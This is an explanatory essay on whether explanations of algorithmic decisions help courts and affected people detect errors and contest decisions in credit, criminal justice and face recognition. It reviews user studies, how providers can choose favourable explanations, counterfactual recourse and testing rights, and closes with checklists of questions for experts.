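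The eight judges and the lay people all saw correct counterfactuals about a tool for assessing defendants. The lay people were rating the software, and they learned something about it from the counterfactuals. The judges, however, were deciding what to do with a defendant and couldn't see how a hypothetical defendant was relevant. A judge who had to rule on whether the tool was admissible might find the same counterfactuals useful.

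Explanations might also improve people's own decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. The researchers attached the same criminal histories to people of different races and sexes, so any difference in treatment had to come from the participants or the advice. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a picture of how ethnically biased the AI was.

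People showed significantly less racial and sex bias in their decisions with the pictures than when they worked alone. Compared with the recommendations alone, the pictures improved fairness only marginally and also improved performance on the task.

But the bias pictures came from a random number generator and didn't describe any actual model, so their accuracy can't explain the benefit. Perhaps they reminded people to think about bias, in which case a printed notice might work as well. Simulating the explanations was a reasonable way to control the experiment, but it means the study can't show whether people would notice a model that really was biased.

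### Trust and appeals

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, describes a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

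On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. People who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing. The researchers think explanations make the process feel fairer, mostly because they signal respect. Respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

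Courts may welcome this finding, but the ruling was imaginary, so there was no right or wrong outcome for anybody to detect. Suppose that 20 out of 100 unfavourable rulings are mistaken and that half of all losers appeal. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for sound and mistaken rulings alike, eight of the mistaken rulings will reach a higher court instead of ten. A good explanation would discourage appeals against the 80 sound rulings and encourage them against the other 20. The figures in the press release can't show whether real explanations do that. Treating people with respect is good in itself, but if respect accounts for most of the effect, a courteous explanation that misdescribes the system might reduce appeals just as much. That would undermine the right to contest decisions, which explanations are supposed to support.

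*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) shows how an explanation can help and harm at once. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI, and some of them also saw which inputs had influenced the advice. The researchers were interested in cases where people abandon an initially correct answer for wrong advice from the AI. A loan officer might do this after correctly judging an applicant to be sound, if the system recommended refusal and highlighted her debts.

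The more transparent people found the AI, the less often they made this mistake. But people who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and felt more strongly that it was responsible for the result, and both of these went with making the mistake more often. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI was right and the person had started out wrong, so the added trust led people to accept bad advice without helping them accept good advice.

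Because the researchers could assign people to see explanations but not to feel trust, the evidence for the pathway through trust comes from a statistical model of how people's answers were correlated. Some other difference between people might account for part of that correlation. A judge deciding on a person's liberty may also think harder than somebody guessing a price.

People may catch fewer of a model's mistakes when they read a fluent explanation than when they see a plain number. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post, describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues in which people worked with a language model that was sometimes wrong. People who read the model's written explanation caught 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who saw only its own estimate of how likely it was to be right caught 37.5%. The first version of the researchers'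 paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox".

In August 2026, the researchers posted a revised version under a more cautious title. It reports that the differences in catching errors between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055, against the usual threshold of .05). The differences could well be real, but a lawyer who cites the two percentages as an established finding would be relying on a conclusion the researchers have withdrawn.

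### How close do these studies come to a real review?

| Study | Who took part | Material | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 40 lay people | Maps from fair and biased networks | Detecting an error |
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 judges | Invented defendants based on real cases | Whether decisions changed; brief questions about predicting the tool |
| Namazov and colleagues | 2 legal experts | 10 real cases, already decided | Whether passages were convincing, which is closest to feeling informed |
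| Rogers and Vanderplas | 569 mock jurors | Invented trial | Feeling informed; verdicts |
| Dodge and colleagues | 160 lay people | Predictions from real records | Detecting an error, through fairness ratings |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 lay people | Partly synthetic records | Fairness and accuracy of people's own decisions |
| Dublin study, from ResponseSource | 859 lay people | Imagined ruling | Trust and intention to appeal, which are closest to feeling informed |
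| Matschak and colleagues | 200 online participants | Price estimates | Detecting an error, by resisting wrong advice |

Only ten of these participants were judges or legal experts, and nobody in any of the studies made a decision that took effect. The studies hardly measured how well people could predict the system, which the experiments on feature visualisation measured at length. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project on AI assistance for judges that starts from "a lack of empirical insight" and too little collaboration with judges, lawyers and the public.

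The gap exists partly for practical reasons. Judges have little time, and Rogers and Vanderplas regard research on actual jury pools as nearly impossible because of privacy, cost and access. But researchers could run much more realistic studies without using live cases. They could take closed cases in which the truth later came out, and mix false face matches like Dillon's with correct ones. Some judges would see only the system's output, some would also see its real explanation, and some would instead see an explanation taken from another case. If the real explanations help detect errors, the judges who see them should reject more of the false matches than the other two groups do, without rejecting more of the true ones.

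## What should a reviewer ask for when the other side supplies the explanation?

In the experiments with judges and lay people, researchers with no stake in the decisions chose the explanations. In a real dispute, the bank, software vendor or police force whose decision is under review usually supplies the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are therefore of very little use for checking the provider.

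Explanations can be given in cooperative or adversarial settings. When engineers look for a fault in their own network, or a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, everybody wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant might use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated against her, so it has good reason to prefer one that gives her nothing to attack.

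### Four choices that shape the explanation

The bank can get such an explanation without lying, because it chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and the model itself, and each choice can change the result.

Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same model's prediction of whether one person in US census data earned more than $50,000. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. In an artificial example with two groups of people, they changed only the reference data, from one group to everybody, and the attribution moved almost entirely from one input to the other.

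The choice of model is harder for an outsider to question, because several models often do a task about equally well. On diabetes records, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On breast tumour data, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for one trained on random labels, so a judge who saw only the explanations would have struggled to identify the one that worked.

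According to Bordt and colleagues, nobody can refute the bank's choice of explanation method by producing the true explanation, because a complicated model doesn't have one. A court can rule out absurd methods, but it has no objective ground for choosing among the many that remain. Companies can also manipulate explanations.

The evidence comes from tables of data with 8 to 30 inputs, not from images. The researchers also didn't measure how often a bank could get the explanation it wanted, such as one that never mentions postcodes.

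### Would fixed methods, disclosure or reruns help?

A regulator could remove some of these choices by prescribing one method, one baseline and all the settings. The American commentary on credit refusals does this in part by describing two acceptable baselines. With only one baseline, the toy lender could no longer choose between debts and income as the principal reason for refusing the same applicant. With only one method, it could not try several and keep the most convenient result. It would still choose the model, and the prescribed method might not answer the applicant's question. Even without such a rule, a reviewer can ask when the provider chose its method.

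A reviewer who is given the code, the model and the training data could check that the provider ran the method properly. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but point out that the reviewer still couldn't show that a different baseline would have been more correct.

The bank has the most freedom when it supplies a picture or a list of scores without saying what follows from it. A reviewer can reduce that freedom by asking for the claim in words. If the bank states, for example, that it would have refused the applicant even without the default on her file, a single run of the model can prove that claim wrong.

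A reviewer with access can also rerun the provider's method with other reasonable settings. If the main reason in the explanation changes, a lawyer can question the expert about it. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who can do this should ignore the explanation and run the system on inputs of their own choosing. For a lender with 20 inputs, they are probably right. A photograph can be changed in too many ways to test them all, but a heat map can suggest where to start, as it did with the tag on the horse photographs. Because the provider has no reason to highlight a flaw in its own system, the reviewer should produce the heat map. Bordt and colleagues don't object to tests that resemble explanation methods, provided the examiner designs and runs them.

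### What American public defenders can examine

Reviewers often have much less access than this. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports attempts by 17 people in the American public defence community to challenge face recognition, gunshot detection and DNA software. Most of them were lawyers for defendants who can't afford one.

Sometimes the lawyers didn't know there was anything to challenge. Several believed the police had hidden their use of face recognition, so that the file showed only that a witness had picked the client out of a set of photographs. When the police did disclose a search, the records could be incomplete. One participant said officers had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 results. A lawyer for somebody like Robert Dillon would want to know how closely the other candidates matched.

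Police often described a match as an investigative lead. Prosecutors then didn't offer it as evidence at trial, so the defence couldn't get a hearing on its reliability. One defender asked courts to allow such hearings anyway, but most refused.

The DNA software takes two hypotheses about who contributed to a sample and compares how well each explains it. Participants said that laboratories typically ran it only on the prosecution's hypotheses. This resembles the baseline problem, because whoever chooses the comparison influences the resulting number. The defence could ask for another run, but some laboratories told prosecutors about these requests, which revealed the defence's strategy.

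Trade secrecy blocked many requests. Read strictly, one company's confidentiality agreement would have barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. When defenders came close to a serious challenge, the prosecution or the company sometimes withdrew the evidence, or the prosecution offered a better plea deal. That helped the client, but the next defendant's lawyer learned nothing about the software.

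Jin and Salehi interviewed only people on the defence side, and 17 interviews can't show how common these problems are. Some participants had no difficulty with their local laboratory. The interviews were also about reliability, so participants naturally talked about tests and records. Still, a heat map wouldn't have solved any of the problems above.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to help people understand, contest and change automated decisions without opening up the model. If x is the applicant's file, the method looks for the file x′ that solves

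minimise distance(x, x′), provided that the decision for x′ differs from the decision for x.

The result depends on how one measures distance. The toy lender refused an applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000, who was two points short. Three reasonable measures give her three different explanations:

| How the lender measures distance | Nearest file that gets the loan |
|---|---|
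| Straight line on a graph of income against debts | Income $32,000, debts $16,000 |
| Change in income plus change in debts | Income $30,000, debts $15,000 |
| The same sum, after dividing each change by a typical difference between applicants (say $30,000 for income and $10,000 for debts) | Income $40,000, debts $20,000 |

All three statements are true, and the number a lender can choose from grows quickly with more inputs. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision. An applicant could therefore follow the advice for a year and find that it no longer works because the bank has replaced its model.

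The great advantage of counterfactuals over attributions is that anyone with access to the model can check them. If the lender claims that debts of $15,000 would have been low enough for approval, a reviewer can enter that figure and check the result. This test shows whether the claim is true, but it doesn't show which other true counterfactuals the lender left out.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos) tested whether counterfactuals help people to reapply. Participants played career counsellors and chose courses for students an algorithm had rejected for an internship. Some saw a counterfactual, and others saw a simple list of the main reasons, like the one American lenders send. Both groups got students accepted about equally often. But the algorithm did not take the course timetable into account. When the timetable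 made the suggested courses slow to finish, students whose counsellors had seen a counterfactual were accepted later.

Seeing two counterfactuals raised the success rate but didn't remove the delay. Participants liked the list of reasons least, although it often helped them as much or more. A refused borrower would benefit from asking for both the main reasons and several counterfactuals, since the bank doesn't know which changes are practical for her.

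### What would show that the decision was wrong?

A counterfactual shows the applicant how to get a different decision next time. If she thinks this refusal was a mistake, she needs other evidence. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (May 2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König try to define that evidence.

A refusal can be judged by the lender's own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with details x would repay, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender will accept. The lender never knows p(x) and has only a model's estimate of it. It may also have some of the applicant's details wrong. Its refusal is open to challenge if the estimate for the details on file is below τ but the true probability for her real details is above τ. Her case is even stronger if she can show that she would have repaid, but nobody can observe that in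 advance.

Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved a rejected applicant if she had $100 less debt. She may feel that two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval rather than her rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, the method that produces if-then rules. Even when people combine these explanations with correct intuitions, they learn only that the model makes an error on the applicant's file or a similar one. The intuition also may not apply, since a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

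They name three kinds of evidence that should count for more.

*Equally good models disagree about her.* A company's choice of model depends partly on arbitrary things, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Suppose it trains 100 models by the same process, all good enough to use, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The refusal may still be correct, but the outcome depended partly on luck. Agreement between the models would prove less, because all 100 could share the same flaw.

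*The lender used incorrect data.* If $5,000 of the applicant's debts belong to somebody with the same name, her true debts are $15,000, her score is 3 and she should get the loan. To show this, she needs to see the data the lender used and run the model on a corrected version. The lender can hardly object that the model is unreliable, because it relied on the same model to refuse her.

*The system left out something important.* If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. The flag may have been reasonable given the evidence the software had, but it shouldn't stand in light of the new evidence. No formula shows how much the notes should count, so a person with the authority to change the decision has to weigh them.

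Incorrect data is probably the easiest of these to prove when interests conflict, because the applicant may have her own documents. Evidence of disagreement between models has to come from the company that trained them, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply such evidence and who should mediate. They think the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three kinds, including limited access to the model to try other inputs, but the Court of Justice didn't go that far in CK's case. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside discrimination, so a lender that accurately applies an unfair rule would pass their test.

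### Models simple enough to read

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) recommends models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or points systems. The explanation of such a model is the calculation itself, so the provider can't choose a flattering method to describe it. Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett have made the same case for criminal justice.

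The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. Rudin says they don't have to, especially when the data is a table of meaningful inputs such as income and debts. Bordt and colleagues report that a complex model was right 76% of the time on the German credit data and a simple one 74%. On the diabetes records, the figures were 74% and 71%. They give no margins of error, and more work on the simple models might have narrowed the gap. But two or three extra mistakes per hundred people could matter a great deal to the people affected.

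A reviewer can ask the provider to compare its model's accuracy with that of a model people can read. If the readable model would be just as accurate, the provider needs another reason for using the unreadable one. This argument is weaker for face recognition, where the inputs are pixels and nobody can state a short rule for telling two faces apart.

A provider can still mislead a reviewer with a readable model, because the provider chooses the inputs and the training data. A rule about postcodes, for example, may be easy to read even though its effect on a minority is hard to see. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them where the parties' interests conflict.

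### Testing the system instead

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a legal right to test a system with altered inputs, without seeing the code and before any lawsuit. With that right, Eric Loomis could have changed his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire one at a time and seen how each change affected his risk score, while the developer kept its formula secret.

To show where challenges fail, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 19 countries, 120 of them resolved. People who had obtained some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who had none succeeded in 1 of 11. The difference is too large to be the effect of access alone. Stewart warns that stronger cases are more likely to get far enough for a court to grant access, and one person did all the coding. The coding rules add to the problem, because in borderline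 cases Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, and people with good cases usually can.

A reviewer needs error rates for each group to see whether a system treats groups differently, because a test on one person's file can't show this. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 70 in the other. The lender wrongly refuses 10% of those who would have repaid in the first group and 30% in the second. But lenders don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, so part of the comparison has to be an estimate.

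Testers of face recognition are better off, because they can test it on photographs of people they can identify and count the false matches by skin tone, age and picture quality. They still have to decide what counts as an error. One of Jin and Salehi's participants asked what to do with a list of ten candidates that includes the right person. A tester could count that list as a success or as nine false matches, and a vendor would presumably prefer the first. Even an undisputed error rate shows only how far to trust a match, not whether the match with Dillon was false.

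### Justifying the decision

Górski thinks that refused borrowers need a justification more than an account of the technology. In August 2026 he compared a bank that uses a credit score to a court that hears an expert. A Polish court isn't bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify its judgment merely by citing that opinion. He thinks a bank should likewise have to give its own reasons. Under the European data protection guidelines he draws on, the bank would describe the kinds of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the applicant's profile and how the profile affected the decision.

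This lets the applicant argue that her postcode is irrelevant to whether she will repay, which is easier than disputing a SHAP score of 0.2. But a well-argued justification may have nothing to do with what the network relied on. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft such justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. Without a check on the scoring system, that would make it very easy to produce plausible but unfaithful reasons.

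A justification therefore needs testing as much as a heat map does. If the bank writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, a reviewer should be able to lower the debts, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. The reviewer should also be able to run the same test by changing only the postcode. The tests show which factors the system responds to, and the justification lets a court decide whether the bank was entitled to use them.

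### Questions for the expert

Sarpong and Commey list ten things that anyone who publishes an attribution should report, from the model and the baseline to the method's known weaknesses. Their sample report on a credit model fits in one paragraph, and an expert who can't provide a similar one probably doesn't know what the scores mean. The sample identifies the output (the probability of default), the 14 inputs and the 1,000 past records used as the baseline, and gives the results of two checks. It also includes a warning that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated, so the scores understate their joint effect.

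The checklist is a proposal from July 2026, not an agreed standard, and it covers only attribution. It was written for researchers, so it leaves out who chose the method and what they discarded. The questions below add those points, and others about feature visualisation based on the experiments described earlier.

**For either kind of explanation**

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
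| What do you claim that this shows? | A statement that a test could disprove, such as "covering the glare lowers the match score by at least ten points" | "It shows how the AI thinks" |
| Which model and which output does it explain? | The version that made this decision, and the score that decided it | A newer version, or "the system in general" |
| Who chose the method and settings, when, and what else did you try? | A record made before anyone saw the results, with all the other maps or pictures attached | "We chose the clearest one" |
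| May our own expert run the system? | Yes, on inputs of our choice, with freedom to tell the court about any fault | "Send us your inputs and we will tell you the relevant results" |

**For a heat map or a list of scores**

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | A named baseline, a reason why it suits this dispute, and the scores under at least one alternative | "The software's default" |
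| What did you put in place of the parts you removed? | A description of the replacement, and similar results with a different one | "We blacked them out", with no further check |
| What did you do to the scores before you coloured the map? | The raw scores, with an account of any smoothing, cut-offs or discarded minus signs | "Red means important" |
| Do you get the same map again? | Several runs, including some on almost identical inputs with almost the same output, and a measure of how much the scores varied | One map from one run |
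| Does the map change when you scramble the network's weights? | Yes, with both maps and the measure used to compare them | "This is a well-known method" |
| What happens when you hide the highlighted parts? | The output changes much more than when the expert hides random parts of the same size | "The map highlights the face, as you would expect" |
| When does this method fail, and could that have happened here? | A specific weakness, such as two inputs that move together, and what the expert did about it | "A theorem proves that this is the only correct method" |

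**For a feature visualisation**

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What in this picture came from outside the network? | A list of the penalties, reference images or image generator used, and a picture made the same way from an untrained network | "The network drew it" |
| What else activates this unit? | Several different pictures, and real photographs that activate it strongly, moderately and hardly at all | One picture with a one-word label |
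| Did this unit affect the decision in this case? | Its activation on the disputed input, and how much the output changed when the expert suppressed it | "The network has a unit for faces, so it recognised his face" |
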